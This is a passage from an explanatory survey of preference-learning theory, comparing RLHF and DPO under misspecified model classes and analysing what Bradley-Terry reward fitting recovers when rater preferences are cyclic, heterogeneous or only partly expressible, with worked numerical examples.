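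GX-Chen and colleagues accept the usual account of mode-seeking and mode-covering for restricted policy classes, and the email example shows why they have to. If formal and casual emails both had a reward of 4, the β = 1 target would give each about 49%, but the best policy that chooses greeting and sign-off independently would still write one kind 96% of the time. The target keeps both modes, and the reverse-KL projection removes one. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more careful on this point than the 2025 one, describing the regulariser as determining both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimises.

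## When RLHF does better than DPO and when it does worse

With an accurate reward model and perfect optimisation, two-stage RLHF finds the best policy in its class, while DPO may not. But a reward model can be too simple to learn the true reward, and DPO does not need one. Which method produces the better policy depends on what the policy class and the reward model class can express.

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They assume raters compare independent draws from the reference policy, and judge each final policy by $J$, its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

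| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the target | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach the target |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | Neither |
| No | No, and one class expresses more than the other | Depends on the case |

A tie is always possible in the second and third rows, so Shi and colleagues give examples in which one method does strictly better.

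### One example, two opposite results

Suppose people like A and B equally and dislike C, with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The policy class is the three-response model from earlier sections, with θ between −2 and 2. The target policy gives A and B just under 50% each and C only 0.0003%. The model cannot match this, because it can make C less likely only by favouring A over B or B over A.

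If the reward model learns all three rewards, RLHF makes this trade by moving θ to 2 or, equally well, to −2. At θ = 2, A has a probability of 86.7%, B 1.6% and C 11.7%, and $J$ rises from the reference policy's 8.00 to 9.93.

DPO stays at θ = 0. Raters split evenly between A and B, and θ = 0 fits that split exactly. Comparisons of A with C push θ up, and comparisons of B with C push it down by the same amount, so the policy never learns to avoid C, although raters almost always reject it.

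RLHF's advantage here relies on good optimisation. By symmetry, the gradient of $J$ is zero at θ = 0, so exact gradient ascent from the reference policy would not move either. But θ = 0 is a minimum of $J$, so any noise in training would push the policy away from it.

Swapping the restrictions reverses the result. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model can only give A, B and C scores of $a$, $-a$ and 0, plus a constant. The conflict that previously affected DPO now affects the reward model, and fitting it gives $a = 0$. Since every response gets the same score, reinforcement learning leaves the reference policy unchanged and $J$ stays at 8.00. DPO reaches the target, where $J$ is 11.59.

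### When both classes fall short

If the reward models can express the policies' implicit rewards and no others, up to a constant for each prompt, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. Reward modelling and DPO minimise the same loss over the same set of rewards, so they find the same reward. DPO's policy is already optimal for that reward, so reinforcement learning on it produces the same policy. This argument holds without the realizability condition in Swamy and colleagues' version.

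When one class is larger, RLHF can do better than DPO even if its reward function fits the raters' preferences worse than a constant would. In another example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0, β = 0.1, and DPO again returns the uniform policy, with $J$ = 0.667. The reward class contains a single function, which scores them at 0.1, −0.1 and 0. It fits worse than a constant because raters are indifferent between A and B. RLHF still reaches $J$ = 0.729, because scoring A above B, though mistaken, moves probability away from C.

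Shi and colleagues conclude that better reward learning yields higher expected value. Their own example shows that "better" has to be judged by the policy the reward produces, not simply by how closely the reward fits the comparisons.

Some of the strict gaps are also tiny. To show that DPO can do better than RLHF when the reward class is the larger one, Shi and colleagues restrict the policy to distributions that give A a probability of at least 99.99%. The best-fitting reward available to RLHF is twice the true one, so RLHF pushes the policy slightly too far. The two values of $J$ differ by about 0.000005.

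### What fresh comparisons can and cannot repair

DPO's limit depends on which pairs raters compare, so one remedy is to change the pairs during training. In online DPO, the current policy keeps generating new pairs for raters to label. Developers can also choose those pairs with Feng and colleagues' PILAF scheme.

When only the policy class is too small, online DPO with PILAF can fail completely. With the rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues prove that it returns to θ = 0 from anywhere in the class. We can see why at θ = 1, where the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0. To approximate the gradient of $J$, PILAF has to recover each pair's shortfall, the true reward difference minus the implicit one, from preference probabilities. It divides the difference between the true and implicit preference probabilities by the slope of the logistic function.

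| Pair | True difference | Implicit difference | Shortfall | Shortfall as PILAF measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 12 | 1 | 11 | 1.4 |
| B minus C | 12 | −1 | 13 | 3.7 |
| A minus B | 0 | 2 | −2 | −3.6 |

The conversion is accurate when the shortfall is small. Here the logistic function has flattened out, so a shortfall of 11 counts as 1.4, while the excess of 2 between A and B counts as 3.6. After weighting the pairs by how often the policy produces them, following the gradient of $J$ still raises θ, but following PILAF's gradient lowers it. Shi and colleagues show that this kind of error grows with the size of the rewards and with how badly the policy fits them. A flexible policy can improve its fit during training, but a misspecified policy may never fit well enough for the approximation to hold.

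Fresh comparisons can help when the reward and policy classes are too small in the same way. Suppose the rewards are changed to 24, 12 and 0, and the reward model is restricted to rewards the policy can express. With comparisons from the uniform reference policy, RLHF and DPO both stop at θ ≈ 0.76, which gives A a probability of 59%, B 13% and C 28%. Comparisons of B with C keep θ low because the policy can make B more likely than C only if θ is negative.

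That obstacle shrinks when the pairs come from the current policy. As A becomes more likely, B becomes rarer, so the policy seldom produces a pair of B and C. Online DPO therefore raises θ to its limit of 2, where pairs of A and C are 55 times as common as pairs of B and C. $J$ rises from 15.6 to 20.3. The model still gets the preference between B and C wrong, but this error has little effect because the policy rarely produces B.

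This advantage comes more from the new ratings than from DPO, so an RLHF developer who collected new comparisons and refitted the reward model could also benefit. The improvement isn't guaranteed either. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO with PILAF stays at the reference policy, whether or not the reward class is also restricted.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be safe and helpful. They then treated an existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2-large, as the true reward.

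They created a weak policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and compared it with a policy whose weights could all change. For the weak reward model, they trained only the last block and a new scoring layer on the dataset's safety comparisons. The strong reward model was the true reward. Each condition used 10,000 training prompts and three random seeds.

The DPO runs were online and used the exact preference probabilities implied by the true reward. The RLHF runs fitted implicit reward differences to those of the reward model by least squares instead of using PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Shi and colleagues found least squares more stable.

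| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF gains a clear advantage as the rewards are scaled up |
| Strong | Weak | RLHF better |
| Weak | Strong | DPO better |
| Weak | Weak | DPO better |

The middle two rows match the theory, and the last is compatible with it. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead in the last row to a reward model that was too weak.

The first row makes the second harder to interpret. If the full network contained the target and training had converged, the two methods should have tied at every reward scale. They did not, and Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to error in online DPO's approximation to $J$. The same error could give RLHF an advantage with a half-frozen network even if that network contained the target. In the third row, the RLHF runs relied on a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons, while the DPO runs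 had access to the true reward's preferences. Some of DPO's lead may therefore reflect limited data, or disagreement between the dataset's labels and the reward model used as the true reward.

### Why tuning β can favour DPO

An earlier comparison by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, reaches a similar conclusion about weak reward models by a different route. They study rewards that are weighted sums of $d_R$ features and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of $d_P$ features, up to a normalising constant. They measure a policy by how far its average reward falls below the highest possible average reward, with no KL penalty:

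$$G(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}r^* - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}r^*.$$

Suppose the best reward in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every response. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds after $n$ comparisons are

$$G_{\text{RLHF}} \lesssim D + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + 2\varepsilon, \qquad G_{\text{DPO}} \lesssim D + \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \min\{2\varepsilon,\ \beta K\}.$$

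$D$ is the reward lost to the KL penalty, and it shrinks with β as long as the best policy is not too far from the reference. $K$ is the divergence KL(approximation || target), where the approximation is the best one to the target in the policy class. More data cannot reduce the $2\varepsilon$ in RLHF's bound. For DPO, a developer can set β in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If $K$ stays bounded, using 100 times as much data then cuts each of the last two terms in DPO's bound by a factor of ten.

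This strategy makes sense only because $G$ leaves out the penalty. Under $G$, β is a training setting that the developer can change freely, whereas under $J$ it is part of the standard, so changing it also changes the target. In the first three-response example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1, the target policy has the best possible $J$ but a $G$ of 0.42, because it sometimes gives answers other than B. Shi and colleagues prefer $J$ because both methods were designed to optimise it and because $G$ adds an unavoidable shortfall of this kind to both.

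The result also requires the policy class to contain the target, as Nika and colleagues assume in this part of their analysis. In that case $K$ is zero, and the result agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding for a weak reward model and a strong policy. Without that assumption, lowering β may not help. In the earlier example with pair weights of 1 : 10 : 1, lowering β only made DPO concentrate on A instead of the best response, B.

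The size of RLHF's constant also seems to depend on the reward model converging to a fit within $\varepsilon$ of the truth everywhere, but the weighted projection can be much further off on pairs that raters rarely compare.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

Reinforcement learning often does better than DPO even when developers build the reward model and the policy from the same network, as they often do. The two classes are then similar, so theory predicts that the methods will perform equally well. A reward model cannot contain more information about the raters than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. Swamy and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find out why reinforcement learning still does better.

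They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the results. To avoid comparing different optimisers, they used DPO in every condition. For the offline runs, they trained on human comparisons. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a preference pair. Unlike the online DPO that Shi and colleagues analyse, this procedure used no new human ratings. The reward model had the same starting point and training data as the offline policy.

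The online runs still won, even with the same number of gradient steps. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Better regularisation.** Song and colleagues had shown that offline methods can fail to keep a policy near the reference. But the online and offline runs used the same regulariser, and the gap remained.
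- **Easier optimisation.** Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find even if they contain no new information. Adding prompts nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.
- **More varied data.** Reward models might make better use of comparisons from many sources. When all the summaries came from one policy and GPT-4o chose the winners, an online round still improved the offline policy.
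- **Better generalisation to new responses.** Reward models did choose better summaries from a policy's samples than DPO's implicit rewards did. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons from the original distribution, so unfamiliar responses could not be the whole explanation.

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. They call this a generation-verification gap. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model can learn a good reward from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches the whole policy class. Their proposal fits the earlier point that a policy must encode a soft value after every partial response.

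Their theorem makes the idea precise for the case with an entropy bonus instead of a reference policy. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ be a set of simple rewards, and let $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ contain the best policy for each of them. RLHF with rewards from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$ gives the same result as maximum likelihood over $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$. This holds if the policy class contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward and the implicit reward of the maximum-likelihood policy belongs to $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. The theorem describes which policies RLHF searches, but it does not prove that real rewards are simple or that networks learn them with less data.

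Shi and colleagues show that, in their two-token task, a suitable reward estimator has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ when the reward depends on $k$ of $d$ features, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. They cite work that found $k/d$ between 4.2% and 7.5% for a fine-tuned reward model. With 4,096 features and $k/d$ = 5%, the two rates differ by a factor of only about 2.4, ignoring constants. In their tests on GPT-2-large with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

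The most direct evidence for a generation-verification gap comes from tasks designed to remove it. When Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, so that writing one required little planning, an online round improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In another test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary. Computing this score requires the reference summary, and a model that has the reference can copy it. The online round did not improve results, although another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as full-sized ones, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy.

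However, the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. The reward model had never seen the reference summaries for new prompts, so it may have predicted the score badly, and a bad reward model would not help whether or not judging is easier than writing.

### What remains undecided for large models

The generation-verification argument concerns estimation error, so if it is right, the gap between online and offline training should disappear with unlimited data. If the policy class is too small, the gap can remain even then. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate. They infer that closing it would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains. But projection error could also produce a constant gap, and their dataset is too small to distinguish the two explanations.

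Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and cite studies of larger models for support. For example, reinforcement learning beat DPO in comparisons on Llama and Tulu 2 models when the reward signal was good, and DPO beat PPO in an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues where PPO used a weak reward model. These results are consistent with the theory, but a reward model can also be weak because it had too little training or data, not only because its model class is too small.

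Model size also does not show which case applies. InstructGPT's policy was far larger than its reward model, but it also had a harder function to learn, so the reward class was not necessarily the main limitation, the case in which DPO should have the advantage. Lambert finds that reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons, but this does not identify the case either, because limited data can favour RLHF even when both classes contain their targets.

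## What is learned when no single reward fits the preferences

The comparison of RLHF with DPO assumed that one true reward explains the raters' choices. If no reward does, there is no target policy, but both methods still converge to some policy. To isolate this problem, suppose at first that reward models and policies can be any functions, so that only the Bradley-Terry model can be wrong.

### A reward that gets the total wins right

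Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the share of raters who choose $y$ over $y'$ for a given prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting the Bradley-Terry model projects these shares onto the nearest shares that a reward can produce. The distance is again KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. The earlier proof for DPO also applies here, because it doesn't require the preferences to come from a reward.

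Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a simpler description of the limit. With pair weights $w$, the fitted reward $r$ satisfies

$$\sum_{y'} w(y,y')\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'} w(y,y')\,p(y\succ y')\qquad\text{for every } y.$$

The right-hand side is the number of comparisons that $y$ wins, and the left-hand side is the number of wins that the reward predicts. The fitted reward therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every response, but it can be wrong about how often a response beats a particular opponent.

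Pukdee and colleagues used this condition to build a test, starting with preferences over 16 responses that a reward fits exactly. They then moved wins around cycles of three responses without changing any response's total wins. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. The fitted rewards approached the same values in both cases, so a developer could not have detected the cycles from the rewards.

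When developers draw winning responses from a good generator, $p_+$, and losing ones independently from a bad one, $p_-$, the reward that fits the preferences is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Conversely, any preferences that a reward fits could have come from such a process. If developers instead make each winning response by editing the losing one, the two are not independent, and the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong.

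### A cycle of three responses

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. Each of these majority preferences has odds of 2 to 1, so the odds around the cycle multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, whereas under any single reward they would multiply to 1.

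If raters compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one opponent and a third with the other, or half overall. A constant reward predicts exactly that total, so it is the best fit. It treats every comparison as a coin flip, and its excess loss per comparison is

$$\tfrac23\log\frac{2/3}{1/2}+\tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{1/2}\approx 0.057\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural. When no response has a better record than another, RLHF and DPO both return the reference policy, which seems reasonable.

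The result changes if raters compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs. The fitted rewards are then about 0.59 for A, 0.29 for C and 0 for B. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the resulting policy produces A 95% of the time, although two thirds of raters prefer C to A. By symmetry, the developer could have made B or C the most common output by having raters compare a different pair more often.

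### Richer features and the cost of agreement

In practice, a reward model computes features $\phi(x,y)$ of a prompt and response and converts them into a score, so two responses with the same features get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates errors caused by the features from errors caused by using a single score.

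Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference probability for a pair, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be its average over all pairs with the same features. Write $L^*$ for the loss of a predictor that knows every $\bar p$, and $d$, as before, for the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables. Then

$$L(r)-L^*=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d\big(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi\big)}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,d\big(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r)\big)}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

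where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for every pair with the same features. Embedding loss is the information lost by treating different responses as identical. Agreement cost is the remaining conflict between the averaged preferences and any single score.

Suppose the model in the cycle example has only one feature, and A and C have the same value of it. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, so the average preference over B is one half. A constant score fits the averaged preferences perfectly, so the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. Adding a second feature that separates A from C eliminates the embedding loss, but no scores can fit the cycle, so the same 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

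Dong and colleagues prove that agreement cost is at least

$$\frac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\,C^2\big],$$

where the average runs over random triples of responses. $C$ is the sum of the log-odds around a triple, which is zero if a reward fits it, and κ is the smallest value of $\tilde p_\phi(1-\tilde p_\phi)$ among its pairs. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than $\tilde p_\phi$ on any pair. As features become richer, a lower bound on embedding loss falls and a lower bound on agreement cost rises. They conclude that the best number of features can be an intermediate one.

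They tested this with two pretrained text encoders on three datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). On all three, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The same pattern appeared when they used DPO's implicit rewards.

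The total can't rise at the best fit if each richer set of features includes the previous one, because every earlier reward is still available. The observed rise probably comes from how the scores were obtained. The reward-model scores came from gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped too early when there were many scores to fit. The DPO scores were averages of a fixed policy's implicit rewards within each group of responses, with no refitting. The measured shift from embedding loss to agreement cost fits the theory, but it isn't a reason to prefer a smaller model if training reaches the best fit.

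A larger model doesn't solve the problem either, because it must still give each response a single score. Once its features distinguish every response, the embedding loss is zero and the remaining loss depends only on the preferences and the pair weights.

### Ranking by win rate

Disagreement among raters affects what is learned even when it does not produce a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average win rate against the alternatives.

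The condition on total wins explains why. With equal weights, a response with reward $t$ has a predicted win total of $\sum_{y'}\sigma(t-r(y'))$, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. This total rises with $t$, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. If developers draw both responses independently from the reference policy, the same argument shows that the rewards rank responses by how often they beat a random draw from that policy. The argument determines only the order of the rewards, but how far the policy moves also depends on their sizes.

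Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 5% rank them C > B > A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.13 |
| B | 40% | – | 95% | 67.5% | 1.35 |
| C | 40% | 5% | – | 22.5% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often. The reward predicts that A beats B 44% of the time, but the true figure is 60%.

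A's supporters could change this by falsely ranking B last. B's average would then fall to 37.5%, and A would have the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count generally gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues have proposed a method called the "Median-of-MLEs" that largely removes this incentive.

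When the reward class is restricted, maximum likelihood can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents this result, by Luise Ge and colleagues, for rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They assume that each rater's own ranking fits a reward of this form. Any one rater's reward would therefore avoid the mistake, so the class contains better rewards than the one maximum likelihood selects. This cannot happen with unrestricted rewards and equal pair weights, because a response that every rater ranks higher also has a higher Borda count.

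Asking raters to choose from longer lists can make the problem worse. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trained reward models on answers from GPT-3.5, which were usually concise, and from GPT-4, which were usually more informative. When raters compared pairs and most preferred GPT-4's answers, the reward model scored those answers higher. When each list contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, even when a large majority of raters preferred GPT-4's. For example, if 70% of raters want an informative answer and choose among the three at random, each of those gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise answer gets 30%. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to lists then ranks the concise answer first because raters chose it most often.

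Hidden context can also come from the instructions that raters receive. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs that each contained a safe answer and a harmful one elicited by a jailbreak prompt.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
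|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They attribute the combined model's weakness partly to the way it mixes two criteria by Borda count. But any way of averaging the criteria might give a result between the two, so the experiment shows an effect of pooling, not of Borda count specifically. Their method learns a range of scores for each response instead of one. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the failure rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

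### A mild majority and an intense minority

Average utility, meaning how much people benefit on average, is another possible standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to US colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. For the others, the information could determine whether they can afford college.

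For example, suppose that 80% of users have a utility of 0.4 for an answer that mentions the grant and 0.5 for one that leaves it out. For the other 20%, the utilities are 1 and 0. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, 0.52 against 0.40. Suppose also that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing an answer with probability $\sigma(s\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta u$ is its utility minus the other answer's and $s$ measures how strongly choices depend on this difference.

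| Sharpness s | Majority choosing no mention | Minority choosing the mention | All users choosing no mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 73.1% | 47.4% |
| 4.6 | 61.3% | 99.0% | 49.2% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 100.0% | 58.5% |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Noisy choices carry some information about the intensity of preferences, because people split almost evenly only when their preferences are weak. This information disappears as choices become sharper, and above $s \approx 5$ the reward model scores the answer without the grant higher. The Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled choices exactly in every row because there is only one pair, so the reward departs from average utility even though the pooled preferences are not misspecified.

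Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks responses by average utility if raters differ only by independent noise that has the same distribution for every response and meets a mild condition. They also prove that no method can recover this ranking in general, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

### How far average utility can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They define a method's distortion as the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, users choose as in the grant example, and policies can take any form. Their results centre on the quantity

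$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

(Their β is the sharpness $s$ and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) If users choose their least favourite response over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, $s$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

When each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D$ if there are many responses. At $s = 4.6$, suppose 2.3% of users value response $a$ at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, because the minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one. But $a$ has 2.34 times the average utility of any other response, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish it from the others.

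Nash learning from human feedback attains this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, so it needs no reward. In the worst case at $s = 4.6$, it delivers 43% of the best average utility. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent here, have weaker guarantees. Gölz and colleagues showed that without a KL constraint, the distortion of both methods is at most $D^2$ and, when $s$ is large, at least roughly $s$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) has since lowered the upper bound for large $s$ to $2D$. At $s = 4.6$, the new bound guarantees 21% of the best average utility.

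With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $s$. The proof uses three responses. Below is a numerical example with $s = 4.6$.

| Group | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response $a$ has four times the average utility of $b$, and 70% of users prefer it to $b$ in a direct comparison. But suppose developers draw pairs from a pool where $c$ is a hundred times as common as $a$ or $b$. The rewards of $a$ and $b$ then depend almost entirely on how often they beat $c$. Against $c$, $b$ wins 5.9% of the time and $a$ only 5.1%, because the minority supports $b$ so strongly. If the reference policy almost never produces $c$, the KL constraint keeps it rare, and RLHF produces $b$ rather than $a$.

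As in several earlier examples, this failure requires a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. If developers can choose pairs arbitrarily instead of drawing the two responses independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $D$ in all these cases.

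A policy can also do well on average but badly for one group of users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether Nash learning's guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

### Whether a departure from average utility is an error

Average utility requires a common scale for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and comparisons alone do not provide one. In the grant example, leaving out the information would have the higher average utility if the majority's loss were 0.3 instead of 0.1, but without noise the comparisons would be identical in both cases. It is also not obvious that people with stronger preferences should have more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

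Borda count avoids this by counting only how many alternatives a response beats, not by how much. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that Borda count favours consensus options and smooths over sharp disagreement, although it can pass over a response that beats every other one head to head. That happened to A in the example with a 60% majority, but 40% of raters ranked A last and nobody ranked B last. A developer who wants answers that most people can accept might reasonably choose B.

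This defence depends on which alternatives a response is compared with. A win rate against a deliberately chosen set of answers can be a sensible aim. It is much harder to defend choosing A in the three-way cycle merely because raters compared it with B more often, or choosing $b$ over $a$ because of how each fares against a response the policy will almost never give.

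## Which behaviours survive, distort or vanish

From here on, a single true reward again explains the raters' choices, but the model class may be too small to represent it. Raters usually care about several qualities, such as correctness, tone and length. If the model can't express all of them, the effect of training on each quality depends on how that quality correlates with the others.

### What each method balances

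The calculation is easiest for a log-linear policy, whose implicit reward is a weighted sum $\sum_j a_j\phi_j(x,y)$ of fixed features, such as length or politeness, plus a constant for each prompt. Han and colleagues note that a policy with a free probability for every response is the special case in which each response has its own feature.

At the minimum of the DPO loss, the derivative with respect to every coefficient is zero. Differentiating the unlimited-data loss that Gopalan and colleagues study gives

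$$\sum_{x,y,y'} w\,\Big[p^* - \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_j\,\Delta\phi_j\Big)\Big]\,\Delta\phi_k = 0\qquad\text{for every feature } k,$$

where $\Delta\phi_k$ is how much more of feature $k$ the response $y$ has than $y'$. The term in square brackets is the preference residual, which is the share of raters who prefer $y$ minus the share that the policy predicts. Residuals can be large on individual pairs, but they must cancel when weighted by any feature in the class. For a feature that is simply present or absent, such as an apology, the policy must predict correctly how often responses with an apology beat responses without one. With a separate feature for each response, this becomes the earlier condition on total wins.

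For two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward, setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big(\phi_k(x,y),\; r^*(x,y)-\sum_j a_j\phi_j(x,y)\Big)=0\qquad\text{for every feature } k.$$

The second argument of the covariance is the part of the reward that the implicit reward does not explain. At the solution, this remainder is uncorrelated with every feature across outputs sampled from the policy. DPO instead balances its residuals over the pairs that developers chose to label.

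Supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target matches the target's average for every feature, by Hoff and Wakefield's result. RLHF approximately matches these averages when β is large, because RLHF and the target policy both change each feature's average by $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_k,r^*)/\beta$ to first order.

In a neural network, the gradients of the log-probabilities replace the features. The same conditions hold wherever training converges, but these gradients change during training and rarely correspond to a property as easy to name as length.

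Balanced residuals do not guarantee a policy close to the target, even if the class contains one. According to *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), that guarantee also requires that policies far from the target always fit the preferences noticeably worse.

### Three possible fates

A behaviour survives if the model class can express it and it isn't correlated with anything the class can't express. It is distorted if the model uses a feature it can express in place of one it can't. It vanishes if no feature the class can express correlates with it.

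Even a behaviour that survives can become weaker. Suppose that correctness and politeness each add 2 to a response's reward, that half of correct responses and half of incorrect ones are polite, and that the model class can express only correctness. RLHF gives correctness a coefficient of exactly 2, because the omitted politeness reward is uncorrelated with correctness. DPO on random pairs gives it a coefficient of only 1.46. Raters sometimes choose a polite wrong answer over a rude correct one, and a model with no feature for politeness can fit those choices only by giving correctness less weight.

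*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) measured a case in which scores survived a modelling error almost unchanged. A judge compared pairs of items on many features, and the order of presentation influenced its choices. The fitted model used the same position bias for every feature, although the bias actually varied between features. But each item appeared about equally often in each position, so the error mostly cancelled. Allowing a separate bias for each feature changed the scores by a median of only 1% of their spread.

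### Illustration: length in place of correctness

This example and the next use invented numbers. Suppose every pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one, and the longer answer is correct in 80% of pairs. Correctness adds 2 to the reward and length adds nothing, so raters choose the correct answer 88.1% of the time. The model class can express only length.

The longer answer wins $0.8\times 0.881 + 0.2\times 0.119 = 72.8\%$ of comparisons. DPO must match this rate, so it gives length a coefficient of $\log(0.728/0.272)\approx 0.99$, although the true value is 0. If the model class could also express correctness, DPO would give correctness a coefficient of 2 and length a coefficient of 0.

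The distortion depends on how often the longer answer is correct. If it were always correct, the coefficient would be 2. If it were correct in only half the pairs, the coefficient would be 0, and the raters' preference for correct answers would disappear from the policy.

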